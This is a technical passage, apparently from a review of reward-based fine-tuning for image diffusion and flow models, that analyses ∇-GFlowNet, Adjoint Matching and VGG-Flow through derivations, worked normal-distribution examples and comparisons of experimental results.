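On Aesthetic Score, the comparison with DDPO is easy to interpret because the two models ended about equally far from the base model, with FIDs of 317 and 312. ∇-GFlowNet raised the reward by 2.07 and DDPO by only 0.85, though DDPO kept somewhat more diversity. DAG-DB reached nearly the same reward as ∇-GFlowNet but had about half its diversity. Residual DB has the same target distribution as ∇-GFlowNet and differs mainly in not using reward gradients. It did worse on reward, diversity and FID, which is good evidence that the gradients make this target much easier to approach.

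The final scores are less useful for comparing ∇-GFlowNet with ReFL and DRaFT, because those two methods reached much higher rewards and the checkpoint with the highest reward tends to be one where the images have collapsed. To compare the methods fairly at equal rewards, Liu and colleagues plotted diversity and FID against reward for checkpoints saved every five updates. They report that ∇-GFlowNet had the better trade-off on both measures, so stopping ReFL or DRaFT early would not have given the same result on Aesthetic Score.

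The advantage is smaller on HPSv2, where ∇-GFlowNet achieved 84% of DRaFT-LV's reward gain with higher diversity (0.244 versus 0.211) and a lower FID. But it still lost about a third of the base model's diversity, and its FID rose from 563 to about 1,000. How well the method preserves the base model evidently depends a lot on the reward.

DDPO's reported diversity of 0.035 on HPSv2 is almost certainly wrong, because Liu and colleagues plotted diversity in their first technical report on axes that start at 0.1 or higher. A misplaced decimal point would explain the error, since 0.349 fits well between the values for the base model and DAG-DB.

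The ImageReward results are also difficult to interpret. If the rewards are in tenths, as the column heading indicates, DRaFT-LV reached 0.144 and ReFL 0.136, far below residual DB's 0.647, although both first-order methods were well ahead on the other two rewards. Some entries may be in different units. If the heading is right, the training loss may explain the low scores. Liu and colleagues replaced negative rewards with zero for ReFL and DRaFT to stabilise training, so images with negative scores provided no gradient, and the base model's average score was about −0.04. The published trade-off plots, which include both methods and cover rewards from about −0.2 to 0.6, favour this second explanation. Either way, the column is not reliable evidence that ∇-GFlowNet learns faster than direct backpropagation.

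All these experiments measure quality with the same reward model that guided the training. A higher Aesthetic Score with a moderate FID suggests that the pictures improved without collapsing, but the experiments include no separate quality measure, such as the DeQA score used for Flow-GRPO, to show whether ∇-GFlowNet exploited errors in the reward model.

### How much the reverse loss and the base model contribute

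The proof requires the reverse loss, but it made no measurable difference on Aesthetic Score and HPSv2. This is probably because the attenuated guess already provides a reasonable value gradient at every time, so the reward signal does not have to be propagated back from the final image. The forward loss alone does little to make the correction network accurate, since the denoising model can adapt to whatever the network outputs. On these two rewards, training probably relies mostly on the guess, with or without the reverse loss.

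On ImageReward, the two versions did differ. With both losses, the reward was 0.223, the diversity 0.399 and the FID 501. With only the forward loss, the reward rose to 0.533, but diversity fell to 0.359 and the FID rose to 638. The reverse loss may therefore restrain fine-tuning. Because the two versions ended at different rewards, these figures don't show which has the better trade-off between reward and the other two measures.

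The base model's role is also less clear than the theory suggests, because the temperature λ is extremely low. Liu and colleagues set 1/λ to 10,000 for Aesthetic Score and ImageReward and to 500,000 for HPSv2, so that the reward gradient would outweigh the base model's own term. At 1/λ = 10,000, one extra point on Aesthetic Score offsets a KL divergence of 10,000. If the 16,384 numbers in Stable Diffusion's compressed image were independent normal variables, shifting all of them by one standard deviation would produce a KL divergence of only 8,192. Taken literally, the objective would therefore allow a completely different image in exchange for one extra point.

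The fine-tuned model is therefore probably still far from its target after 200 updates. Much of the prior preservation in the experiments may come from early stopping, the attenuation and the penalty on each update, and less from the presence of the base model in the target. The temperature experiments are compatible with this. Liu and colleagues trained with 1/λ at 5,000, 7,000 and 10,000, and higher values gave faster gains in reward, less diversity and a larger departure from the base model. This could be because the targets differ, or because the runs moved at different speeds towards targets that none of them reached.

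Another experiment weakened the base model's influence by changing the target to p_base(x)^η·exp(r(x)/λ), with η equal to 1, 0.7 or 0.3. In the normal example this is N(1/(ηλ), 1/η), so lowering η moves the distribution further towards high rewards and makes it wider. For images, Liu and colleagues approximated the new target by multiplying the base model's score by η. This is not exact, because the result depends on whether the distribution is flattened before or after noise is added. Lowering η made rewards rise faster and improved the trade-off between reward and diversity. Flattening the base distribution can therefore be a better way to get high rewards than lowering λ, which sharpens the target around the highest-scoring images.

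### Speed in updates and in hours

Most of the comparisons measure speed in updates. This favours first-order methods over DDPO, whose updates need no reward gradients. ∇-GFlowNet uses 64 images for every two updates, so 200 updates use about 6,400 images, roughly an eighth of what DDPO needed to reach 7.4 in Clark and colleagues' comparison. DDPO's weak result after 200 updates may therefore reflect a short run as well as an inefficient method.

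Each ∇-GFlowNet update also takes more computation than a DRaFT-1 update. Besides generating the images, it evaluates the base model and the correction network at the selected steps and computes three reward gradients for each step. Liu and colleagues plotted the Aesthetic Score results against running time on eight A100 GPUs, over about 600 minutes, but did not state how long each method took to reach a given reward. The released code includes a faster configuration that uses 32 images per round and may fit on smaller GPUs, possibly with slightly worse prior preservation.

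### Other samplers and models

Liu and colleagues also found a good balance between reward, diversity and prior preservation with a different stochastic sampler that needs only 20 steps instead of 50. The recommended setting in the code's notes for this sampler is to train on 40% of the steps, or eight per image. *Nabla-R2D3* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends ∇-GFlowNet to diffusion models that generate 3D objects, using rewards designed for 2D images.

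For flow matching models, Liu and colleagues propose replacing the ODE with an equivalent SDE, as Flow-GRPO does, and applying residual ∇-DB to the SDE's random steps. They give the equations for this conversion but report no experiments with it.

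## Adjoint Matching

∇-GFlowNet needs a second network because the reward of the one-step prediction gives only a rough estimate of the value gradient. Adjoint Matching, developed by Domingo-Enrich and colleagues, avoids the second network by generating whole pictures, taking the reward's gradient at the end and carrying it back along the denoising path to every earlier step. The derivation comes from stochastic optimal control, the control theory of systems subject to random motion. DPOK, relative trajectory balance and ∇-GFlowNet reach the tilted distribution only if the starting noise has no influence on the finished picture, and the Adjoint Matching paper identifies which samplers meet this condition.

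### A control problem whose cost is a KL divergence

Write the base model's random sampler as dX = b(X, t) dt + σ(t) dB, where the drift b contains the pretrained network. Fine-tuning adds a control u, a vector that depends on the current state and time:

dX = [b(X, t) + σ(t)·u(X, t)] dt + σ(t) dB

The control should raise the reward while pushing as little as possible, so the problem is to minimise

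E[∫₀¹ ½|u(X_t, t)|² dt − r(X₁)/λ].

The quadratic cost equals a KL divergence. In a step of length h, the control shifts the mean by hσu, and the random part has variance hσ². As in DPOK, the KL divergence of the step is the squared shift divided by twice the variance, here h|u|²/2. Adding this up over the steps gives

KL(p_u(path | x₀) ‖ p_base(path | x₀)) = E[∫₀¹ ½|u(X_t, t)|² dt],

where both processes begin at the same noise x₀. Girsanov's theorem makes the argument rigorous for continuous time. Minimising the cost is therefore the same as maximising the average reward minus λ times the KL divergence over paths, which is DPOK's objective with infinitely small steps. The solution is u* = σ·∇V, so the optimal control pushes the state along the value gradient.

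### The initial-value bias

The control acts only once generation has started, so it cannot change how often each starting noise occurs. For every x₀ separately, the best it can do is reweight the base model's paths from that x₀ by exp(r/λ) and normalise them. The joint distribution of noise and picture becomes

p(x₀, x₁) = p_base(x₀, x₁)·exp(r(x₁)/λ − V(x₀, 0)).

This formula has V(x₀, 0), which depends on x₀, where the tilted distribution has a single constant, log Z. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call the resulting error the initial value function bias.

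In the example with two types of picture and λ = 1, suppose there are only two possible starting noises, n₁ and n₂, each occurring half the time. The base model makes type B with probability 0.2 from n₁ and never from n₂, so B's overall probability is 0.1, as before. After fine-tuning, the weights from n₁ are 0.8 for A and 0.2·e² ≈ 1.478 for B, which gives B probability 0.649. From n₂, B's probability stays at 0. Since n₁ still occurs half the time, B ends up with probability 0.324 instead of the 0.451 it has under the tilted distribution. This difference comes from the control problem itself, since 0.324 is its exact solution.

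The bias is worst for a deterministic sampler because each noise sample leads to only one image. That leaves nothing to reweight, so B stays at 0.1.

One remedy is to optimise the starting noise distribution as well as the control, with a KL penalty on each, as Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024) do in *Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control*. They prove that the best starting distribution is the original one reweighted by exp(V(x₀, 0)). In the example, this weight is 2.278 for n₁ and 1 for n₂, so n₁ should occur 69.5% of the time. Then 0.695 · 0.649 gives the correct 0.451. *Fine-tuning of diffusion models via stochastic control* (2024) treats this approach rigorously and extends it to penalties other than the KL divergence.

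The theory is sound, but the reweighted noise no longer has a simple formula. Sampling from it requires an auxiliary model, and Domingo-Enrich and colleagues list learning a value function and solving two control problems among the drawbacks.

### The memoryless noise schedule

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues leave the starting noise alone and change the sampler. If noise and finished picture are independent under the base model, V(x₀, 0) is the same for every x₀. It then equals log Z, and the bias disappears. They call such a sampler memoryless and show that one schedule with this property is

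σ(t)² = 2η_t,

which on the straight path means σ(t) = √(2(1 − t)/t). This is the standard random sampler of diffusion models, but it was new for flow models.

The noise is infinite at t = 0 and falls to zero at t = 1. The large early noise erases the influence of the starting point, and the small later noise leaves the emerging picture intact. *Weighted Adjoint Matching* (Beyler and Bach, 2026) gives a cleaner explanation, which is that with this schedule, the sampler's paths have the same distribution as the paths of the noising process run backwards. Noising a picture completely leaves noise that is independent of the picture, so the sampler's final picture is also independent of its starting noise.

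The normal example, with base N(0, 1) and r(x) = x, has an exact solution for several schedules on the straight path. The correct mean after fine-tuning is 1/λ. The table assumes very small steps and a perfectly solved control problem.

| Noise during fine-tuning | Correlation of start and sample | Mean, sampling with the same noise | Mean, sampling with the ODE |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
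| σ = 1 | 0.46 | 0.79/λ | 0.62/λ |
| σ = 0.7·√((1 − t)/t), as in Flow-GRPO | 0 | 1/λ | 1.61/λ |
| σ = √(2(1 − t)/t) | 0 | 1/λ | 1/λ |

Flow-GRPO's schedule is also memoryless in the limit, so the random sampler reaches the right distribution. However, early changes to the state fade slowly. A displacement at t = 0.025 keeps 42% of its size in the finished sample, compared with 2.6% under the schedule in the last row.

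The last column shows why σ² = 2η_t is special. Under this schedule the drift of a flow model is 2v − κ_t·x, so a control u changes the velocity by σu/2. At the optimum that change is σ²∇V/2 = η_t·∇V, which is the velocity correction for the tilted distribution. The fine-tuned network is then an ordinary flow model for the tilted distribution, and users can run it with any amount of noise, including none. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that no other schedule has this property, and Lee and colleagues derive the same condition in their score-based framework. According to *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026), a model trained with any other schedule must be sampled with that schedule.

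### Carrying the reward gradient backwards

The formula u* = σ·∇V depends on the unknown value function V. The adjoint method estimates ∇V from a single generated path. Let g(t) be the derivative, with respect to X_t, of the scaled final reward minus the remaining control penalty, r(X₁)/λ − ∫ₜ¹ ½|u|² ds, with the later noise held fixed. (Control papers define the adjoint with the opposite sign.) At the end of the path, g(1) = ∇r(X₁)/λ.

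Earlier values follow from the chain rule. One step of the sampler is

X_{t+h} = X_t + h·(b + σu) + √h·σ·ε,

and the noise ε does not depend on X_t, so

g(t) = g(t+h) + h·(∇b + σ∇u)ᵀ g(t+h) − h·(∇u)ᵀu.

Here ∇b and ∇u are Jacobians, the matrices of derivatives with respect to the state. The middle term passes the later derivative back through the dynamics, and the last term accounts for the change in control cost. As h approaches 0, this recursion becomes the adjoint equation, an ODE solved backwards from t = 1. One backward pass through the network gives the product of a transposed Jacobian and a vector, so there is no need to form the matrix.

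The average of g(t) over all paths through a state x is the gradient of the expected payoff from x under the current control. Under the optimal control, that gradient is ∇V. The optimal control therefore satisfies

u*(x, t) = σ(t)·E[g(t) | X_t = x].

Least-squares regression finds conditional averages, which suggests the loss

E[∫₀¹ ½|u_θ(X_t, t) − σ(t)·g(t)|² dt],

where training treats the path and g as constants. This basic version has the same gradient as direct differentiation of the control objective, because the derivative of the square is (∇_θu)ᵀ(u − σg), exactly what the chain rule produces.

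The regression loss has zero derivative only when the control equals σ times the gradient of its own expected payoff. Such a control satisfies the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, the continuous-time counterpart of the soft Bellman equation. That equation has only one solution, so the derivative is zero only at the optimal control u*.

### The lean adjoint

Two terms in the recursion contain the derivative of the control. Together they are h·(∇u)ᵀ(σg − u). At the optimum, σg − u averages to zero over the paths through any given state, and ∇u is fixed once the state is known. The combined term therefore averages to zero too. Adjoint Matching drops it, which leaves the lean adjoint:

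g(t) = g(t+h) + h·(∇b)ᵀ g(t+h), with g(1) = ∇r(X₁)/λ.

The backward calculation now uses only the base model, along a path generated by the fine-tuned model. Until the control is optimal, the lean adjoint is not the gradient of the expected payoff, so the update differs from that of direct differentiation. But Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that u* is still the only control at which the loss has a zero derivative.

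In the normal example with r(x) = x, the lean adjoint on the straight path is t/(λD), with D = t² + (1 − t)². It equals the exact value gradient and is the same on every path, so the regression target is correct from the first update.

With the curved reward r(x) = −2x², λ = 1 and signal fraction 0.25, the target starts out too large and becomes correct once the model has learned the tilted distribution. The reward's gradient at the finished sample x₁ is −4x₁, and the base dynamics halve it on the way back, so g = −2x₁. Before fine-tuning, the finished samples from a noisy state x average 0.5x, so the target averages −x, four times the true value gradient of −0.25x. The unattenuated one-step guess in ∇-GFlowNet has the same error. After the model has learned the tilted distribution, the finished samples from x average only 0.125x, so the target averages −0.25x, which matches the true value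 gradient. Generating new samples after each update therefore serves the same purpose as ∇-GFlowNet's correction network.

Training is not guaranteed to reach the optimal control. Beyler and Bach point out that gradient descent may not reduce the objective or converge when the loss's targets change with the model. The uniqueness result also assumes that the control can be any function. A neural network can change the control only in the directions its weights allow, so training may stop at a control that isn't optimal.

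Dropping terms with zero mean does not always make the target less noisy, although Domingo-Enrich and colleagues suggest that it can. At the optimum in the curved example, the lean adjoint has variance 0.75 and the full adjoint only 0.19, because the terms that the lean adjoint drops partly cancel the randomness of the finished sample. The practical case for the lean adjoint rests on its behavior in large networks. In the image experiments, the full adjoint was much larger in magnitude, which Domingo-Enrich and colleagues consider a big reason for its weaker results.

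### The training loop

For a flow model on the straight path, the base drift is b = 2v_base − x/t. The fine-tuned network v_θ starts as a copy of the base network, and one round of training works as follows.

1. Draw noise for a batch of prompts and generate pictures with the current network and memoryless noise, using X_{t+h} = X_t + h·(2v_θ(X_t, t) − X_t/t) + √h·σ(t)·ε. Store the states but no gradients.
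2. Score each finished picture and differentiate the reward to get g(1) = ∇r(X₁)/λ.
3. Go back through the stored states. At each one, run a backward pass through the base model and apply the lean recursion.
4. At the chosen steps, compute |2(v_θ − v_base)/σ − σg|², with the states and g as constants, and update v_θ by gradient descent.

The loss in the last step equals 4/σ² times |v_θ − v_base − η_t·g|², where g is the reward gradient propagated back along the path. Each update therefore moves the change in velocity, v_θ − v_base, towards η_t·g.

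The published experiments use 40 steps and depart from the theory. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues replace σ, which is infinite at t = 0, with √(2(1 − t + h)/(t + h)), which starts at about 9. The added h in the numerator also leaves slightly more noise near the end than in the theory. They found that this extra noise sped up training considerably, because a σ near zero keeps the velocity close to the base model's. They compute the reward gradient on an image generated without noise in the last step, since leftover noise would distort it.

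Adjoint Matching trains on only 20 of the 40 steps, always including the last ten, and caps the loss at each step, so terms above the cap contribute no gradient. Nearly all the terms from the last ten steps fall below the cap, but only about a quarter of those from the first ten do. Early denoising steps therefore get much less training than later ones, although the proof that the model samples from the tilted distribution requires the correct control at every time.

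Beyler and Bach also had numerical trouble at both ends of the path, in smaller models, but dealt with it differently. They multiply the squared error by 2t(1 − t), which turns it into 4|t·(v_θ − v_base) − (1 − t)·g|². This cancels the infinite factors and leaves the optimal control unchanged.

### Text-to-image experiments

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues at Meta pretrained their own flow matching model on licensed images at 512 × 512 pixels and fine-tuned it on ImageReward. They ran each method three times, with 40,000 training prompts per run, and tested it on 1,000 other prompts. ClipScore measures how well an image matches its prompt. They did not use PickScore or HPSv2 in training. HPSv2 scores here are multiplied by 100, and diversity scores, based on DreamSim, are on a different scale from those in the earlier tables.

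The comparison includes ReFL, DRaFT, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse images. It also includes two older methods for solving the same control problem. The discrete adjoint method differentiates through the whole simulated path, and the continuous adjoint method solves the full adjoint equation. All figures below come from ODE sampling.

| Method | ImageReward (training reward) | ClipScore | PickScore | HPSv2 | Diversity |
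|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.920 | 28.32 | 18.15 | 17.89 | 56.5 |
| DPO | −0.957 | 27.77 | 17.92 | 17.30 | 54.1 |
| ReFL | 0.709 | 30.06 | 19.07 | 23.06 | 32.7 |
| DRaFT-1 | 1.251 | 30.95 | 19.37 | 24.37 | 27.4 |
| DRaFT-40 | 0.424 | 30.07 | 19.45 | 24.06 | 36.5 |
| Discrete adjoint, 1/λ = 12,500 | −0.552 | 29.28 | 18.82 | 19.73 | 53.4 |
| Continuous adjoint, 1/λ = 12,500 | −0.249 | 29.49 | 18.98 | 21.34 | 48.4 |
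| Adjoint Matching, 1/λ = 1,000 | 0.454 | 31.41 | 19.57 | 23.29 | 43.1 |
| Adjoint Matching, 1/λ = 2,500 | 0.671 | 31.64 | 19.71 | 24.12 | 39.9 |
| Adjoint Matching, 1/λ = 12,500 | 0.778 | 31.65 | 19.76 | 24.49 | 37.2 |

DRaFT-1 has by far the highest score on ImageReward, the reward both methods trained on, but Adjoint Matching matches the prompts better, scores higher on PickScore and keeps more diversity. Their HPSv2 scores differ by 0.12, which is less than the standard errors. DRaFT-1's higher ImageReward score therefore came with no detectable improvement on PickScore or HPSv2, which would be expected if part of the gain came from exploiting the reward model.

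DPO's failure here is weak evidence about DPO in general. DPO is usually trained on curated, high-quality images, but these training pairs came from the current model, which was not yet good.

Adjoint Matching's lead over DRaFT-1 in diversity is partly because DRaFT-1 made 4,000 updates in about the time Adjoint Matching made 1,000. It is fairer to compare Adjoint Matching with an earlier DRaFT-1 checkpoint, this time with memoryless sampling for both methods.

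| Method | Updates | Time | ImageReward | ClipScore | HPSv2 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRaFT-1 | 1,000 | 10 hours | 0.913 | 29.80 | 23.63 | 35.2 |
| Adjoint Matching, 1/λ = 12,500 | 250 | 11 hours | 0.299 | 29.61 | 23.67 | 43.4 |
| Adjoint Matching, 1/λ = 12,500 | 1,000 | 43 hours | 0.882 | 30.62 | 24.95 | 34.5 |

At nearly equal ImageReward and diversity, Adjoint Matching scores clearly higher than DRaFT-1 on HPSv2 and ClipScore, but takes more than four times as long. After roughly equal time, the two methods do equally well on HPSv2 and ClipScore, while Adjoint Matching produces more varied images and DRaFT-1 reaches a higher training reward. Stopping DRaFT-1 early therefore recovers much of its lost diversity, but does not give it Adjoint Matching's better transfer to preference models not used in training.

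The gap widens with classifier-free guidance, which strengthens the prompt's influence by extrapolating away from the model's velocity without a prompt. As the guidance weight rises from 1 to 4, HPSv2 goes from 25.61 to 25.50 for Adjoint Matching and from 24.71 to 23.20 for DRaFT-1. Only the network that uses the prompt was fine-tuned, so neither method has a defined target distribution in this setting.

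Two further comparisons test parts of the theory. With constant noise σ = 1 during both training and sampling, Adjoint Matching reached an ImageReward of 0.009, compared with 0.882 for the memoryless schedule at the same λ. The initial-value bias would lead to such a shortfall, but the two samplers also differ in accuracy at 40 steps. The second comparison, with the continuous adjoint, isolates the effect of the terms that Adjoint Matching omits fairly well, because the continuous adjoint has the same gradient as the basic regression loss. The continuous adjoint scored far lower on both ImageReward and HPSv2, but it also made fewer updates (750 instead of 1,000) and used a different cap on the loss.

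These experiments do not show that the fine-tuned model samples from the tilted distribution. Raising 1/λ from 1,000 to 12,500 changes the target greatly but raised ImageReward only from 0.454 to 0.778. With the target fixed and memoryless sampling in both runs, a 50% higher learning rate and a small change to the optimiser's momentum raised ImageReward from 0.882 to 1.130 and lowered diversity from 34.5 to 26.7. A model that had reached its target would not depend on the learning rate. As with ∇-GFlowNet, part of the closeness to the base model evidently comes from stopping training early. Users can still control the trade-off with λ, since across the three settings tested, each increase in the weight on the reward raised the preference scores and lowered diversity.

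### What it costs

Adjoint Matching requires the reward's derivative, which rules out black-box rewards such as GenEval's object counts. It also requires the Jacobian of the base model at every state on the path, because the reward gradient passes through the later steps to reach the early ones. Each update therefore requires 40 evaluations of the current model to generate the images, 40 backward passes through the base model, and further passes through the trained network for the loss.

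Adjoint Matching needs less memory than full backpropagation because each backward pass involves only one step and can discard its intermediate results. An update on 40 images took 156 seconds on two A100 GPUs, compared with 35 seconds for DRaFT-1, 152 for the discrete adjoint and 204 for the continuous adjoint.

The memoryless schedule also requires many small steps because its early noise is very large. With 10 or 20 steps of memoryless sampling, the base model's ImageReward is about −2.28 and its pictures hardly vary, which suggests that generation has failed completely. With 40 steps it is −1.384, still well below the −0.920 of the ODE. Adjoint Matching therefore trains on worse pictures than users would see, and it cannot save time by cutting generation to 10 steps as Flow-GRPO does. The problem largely disappears after training, when the fine-tuned model reaches an ImageReward of 0.607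 and an HPSv2 score of 23.23 with 10 steps of the ODE.

### Changing the objective and cutting the cost

Beyler and Bach question whether the tilted distribution is the right target. Their example has two equally likely clusters of points, centred on a horizontal axis, with variances 0.25 and 0.5. The reward is −x₂²/2, where x₂ is the height above or below the axis, so it favours points near the axis. Ideally, each cluster would flatten and keep its share of the probability. But more of the wider cluster's points are far from the axis, so tilting also moves probability to the narrower cluster, whose share rises to 55% at λ = 0.25. This shift is the same however far apart the clusters are, because the KL divergence does not depend on the distance between samples.

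On this problem, a flow model fine-tuned with Adjoint Matching closely followed the theoretical trade-off between reward and balance, except at high rewards, where the shares were even more unequal than predicted. This is direct evidence that the method can reach the tilted distribution on a problem small enough to check.

Their remedy is to multiply the control cost by a weight w(t) that starts large and falls to 1, because these models determine the broad content of a picture early and the details late. If w drops in a single jump at time t_s, the objective gains an extra penalty on the KL divergence of the path up to t_s. The algorithm hardly changes, as the regression target becomes σg/w. On the two clusters, a weight of 100,000 up to t_s = 0.5 or later raised the reward without changing the shares. With t_s = 0.25, the weight made little difference because the clusters had not yet separated.

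The effect is larger on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with brightness as the reward. A zero covers more of the image than a one, so Adjoint Matching made the images brighter partly by generating more zeros and fewer ones. At an average brightness of 0.176, 18.0% of its samples were zeros and 3.4% were ones. The weighted method reached an average brightness of 0.180 with 10.5% zeros and 9.1% ones. This method no longer targets the tilted distribution, and Beyler and Bach have not yet tried it on large text-to-image models.

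*Efficient Tail-Aware Generative Optimization via Flow Model Fine-Tuning* (Wang, De Santi and colleagues, 2026) keeps the solver but changes the reward to improve the worst pictures instead of the average one. The method uses samples from the base model to find a threshold c, then runs Adjoint Matching once with the reward −max(0, c − r(x))/β, where β is the fraction of pictures that counts as the worst. Only pictures below the threshold produce a gradient. A mirror-image reward favours rare, exceptionally good samples, which suits molecular design.

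Several successors aim to reduce the computation required. *Efficient Adjoint Matching for Fine-tuning Diffusion Models* (2026) identifies the many-step random sampling and the backward adjoint equation as the two most computationally demanding parts. It redesigns the base drift and the terminal cost of the control problem, and reports convergence up to four times faster with comparable or better results. VGG-Flow and the truncated method of Guo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching*, return to the deterministic ODE, which avoids the early noise. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that without a random, memoryless sampler, the solution of the control problem is no longer exactly the tilted distribution.

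## VGG-Flow: learning the value gradient for flow models

Adjoint Matching can fine-tune a flow model only by running it as an SDE, and the memoryless noise is so strong early on that generation needs many small steps. VGG-Flow (value gradient guidance), which Liu and colleagues presented in 2025, fine-tunes the ODE directly. Training can therefore use the same fast sampler as the finished model, which takes 20 Euler steps for Stable Diffusion 3. Like ∇-GFlowNet, VGG-Flow learns a value gradient with the help of a second network and trains the generator to follow it. However, the optimal model no longer samples from the tilted distribution.

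The losses of ∇-GFlowNet cannot be applied to an ODE because they differentiate the log-probability of each denoising step, and a deterministic step has no such density. VGG-Flow instead penalises changes in the velocity, which are easy to compute for any ODE. This also helps when the sampler uses classifier-free guidance. A guided velocity is generally not the velocity of any noising process, so the usual conversion to an SDE is no longer exact, but it can still be the base velocity in a deterministic problem. Liu and colleagues train with guidance, using six times the velocity with the prompt minus five times the velocity without it.

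### Charging for changes in velocity

Write the fine-tuned velocity as v_base + u, where u is the change. VGG-Flow maximises

E[r(X₁) − (λ/2)·∫₀¹ |u(X_t, t)|² dt], with dX/dt = v_base(X, t) + u(X, t).

This objective resembles that of Adjoint Matching, but the penalty is not a KL divergence. In an SDE with noise level σ, changing the drift by u adds |u|²/(2σ²) to the KL divergence per unit of time. This term becomes infinite as σ goes to zero, so a KL penalty on the paths of an ODE would rule out any change to the drift. VGG-Flow leaves out the factor 1/σ². Mammadov, Huang and colleagues (2026) study the same deterministic problem in *WTF?!* and show that it is a rescaled small-noise limit of the stochastic one.

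### The Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation

Let U(x, t) be the best achievable value of r(X₁)/λ − ½∫ₜ¹ |u|² ds, starting from state x at time t. U serves the same purpose as the value V, except that it is the value of the single best continuation from x rather than an average over the many pictures that random denoising could produce from x.

Over a short time h, the best plan makes the best immediate change and then continues optimally:

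U(x, t) = max_u [U(x + h·(v_base + u), t + h) − h·|u|²/2]

Expanding to first order in h, subtracting U(x, t) from both sides and dividing by h gives the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman (HJB) equation:

0 = ∂U/∂t + max_u [∇U·(v_base + u) − |u|²/2]

The expression in brackets is quadratic in u and is largest at u* = ∇U. This is the matching rule: the change in velocity should equal the gradient of U. Substituting it back leaves

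∂U/∂t + ∇U·v_base + ½|∇U|² = 0, with U(x, 1) = r(x)/λ.

The corresponding equation for V has an extra term, σ²/2 times the sum of the second derivatives of V, which accounts for future noise.

Only the gradient of U is needed, so Liu and colleagues differentiate the equation with respect to x. With g = ∇U, this gives the consistency equation:

∂g/∂t + (∇g)ᵀ(v_base + g) + (∇v_base)ᵀg = 0, with g(x, 1) = ∇r(x)/λ

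The first two terms add up to the rate at which g changes along a path with the optimal velocity v_base + g, so along this path dg/dt = −(∇v_base)ᵀg. This is the lean adjoint equation with the ODE's velocity as the drift. Adjoint Matching solves an equation of this type along every path. VGG-Flow trains a network to satisfy it at all states, so it can train on a few states from a path without processing the rest.

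### What the new target is in the normal example

The normal example shows how far the new target is from the tilted distribution. Liu and colleagues do not include this calculation, but it uses only their matching rule and consistency equation. The base model produces N(0, 1), the reward is r(x) = x, and the path is the straight line x_t = t·x₁ + (1 − t)·ε, so x_t has variance D = t² + (1 − t)².

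1. The base velocity is the average of x₁ − ε given x_t = x. The covariance of x₁ − ε with x_t is t − (1 − t) = 2t − 1, so v_base = (2t − 1)·x/D.
2. The reward has the same slope everywhere, so g depends only on time and ∇g = 0. The consistency equation becomes dg/dt = −(2t − 1)·g/D, with g(1) = 1/λ. Since the derivative of D is 2(2t − 1), the solution is g(t) = 1/(λ√D).
3. The fine-tuned flow is dX/dt = (2t − 1)·X/D + 1/(λ√D). Setting Y = X/√D cancels the base velocity and leaves dY/dt = 1/(λD).
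4. D equals 1 at both ends of the path, so Y = X there, and X₁ = X₀ + (1/λ)·∫₀¹ dt/D. Substituting s = 2t − 1 turns the integral into ∫₋₁¹ ds/(1 + s²) = π/2.

The optimal control therefore shifts every sample by π/(2λ) ≈ 1.57/λ and produces N(π/(2λ), 1). The tilted distribution is N(1/λ, 1), so at the same λ, the mean of VGG-Flow's target is 57% further from the base model's mean.

The two targets also require different changes in velocity. The table gives these changes multiplied by λ.

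| Time | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal deterministic control, 1/√D | 1 | 1.26 | 1.41 | 1.26 | 1 |
| Correction for the tilted distribution, (1 − t)/D | 1 | 1.20 | 1 | 0.40 | 0 |

The correction for the tilted distribution falls to zero by the end, while the deterministic control stays at full strength. Guo and colleagues derive the same profile for the deterministic control, which peaks at t = 0.5.

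### Moving samples instead of reweighting them

For this reward, setting λ to π/2 times its intended value would recover the tilted distribution. That correction does not work for other rewards. In the normal example, the cheapest way to change a sample's endpoint from x₀ to y costs (y − x₀)²/π. This follows from step 3, because the cheapest control has dY/dt proportional to 1/D. For any reward, the optimal control therefore sends each starting noise x₀ to the point y that maximises

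r(y)/λ − (y − x₀)²/π.

With the quadratic reward r(x) = −2x² and λ = 1, the best endpoint is x₀/(1 + 2π). The fine-tuned samples have variance 0.019, compared with 0.2 for the tilted distribution. Matching the tilted variance would require λ ≈ 5.1, not π/2 ≈ 1.57.

Mammadov and colleagues prove in general that, for each starting noise, the optimal control leads to the endpoint that best balances reward against steering cost. This is an optimal transport problem, one that minimises the cost of moving probability from one place to another. Their result gives a deterministic sampler a definite target, though the formula for the tilted distribution no longer applies. This answers Beyler and Bach's objection that such a sampler leaves the fine-tuned distribution uncharacterised.

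A version of the two-type example shows how much the two targets can differ. Let the base model produce N(0, 1), and let type B be the samples above 1.28, which have probability 0.1. Samples in B have reward 2, all others have reward 0, and λ = 1. Tilting raises the probability of B to 0.451 and keeps the relative frequencies within B the same. The deterministic control moves a sample into B whenever the cost is below 2, which means the distance is less than √(2π) ≈ 2.51. Type B then has probability 0.89, and 79% of all samples sit exactly on its boundary. The resulting distribution has infinite KL divergence from the base model, although the steering cost is small.

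The example suggests that the transport cost protects less well than tilting against some forms of reward hacking. Tilting gives little weight to a high-scoring pattern that the base model almost never produces. The transport cost depends instead on how far the pattern is from an ordinary picture, and neural networks often respond strongly to small changes in an image.

Transport can also help by counteracting the shift of probability between distant clusters that Beyler and Bach criticise in tilting. When the penalty for moving a sample grows with distance, improving the sample within its own cluster is usually penalised less than moving it to another. The exceptions are paths near the boundary between clusters early in generation, when a small push can still change which cluster they end up in.

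Liu and colleagues justify their penalty with two bounds. One is on the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between the fine-tuned and base distributions, which measures how far samples must move to turn one distribution into the other. They prove that this squared distance is at most e^(2L+1) times the average of ∫|u|² dt, where L limits how quickly the base velocity changes from one state to another. In the normal example, L = 1 and the bound is about 13 times the true squared distance. It would be far looser for an image network with a large L.

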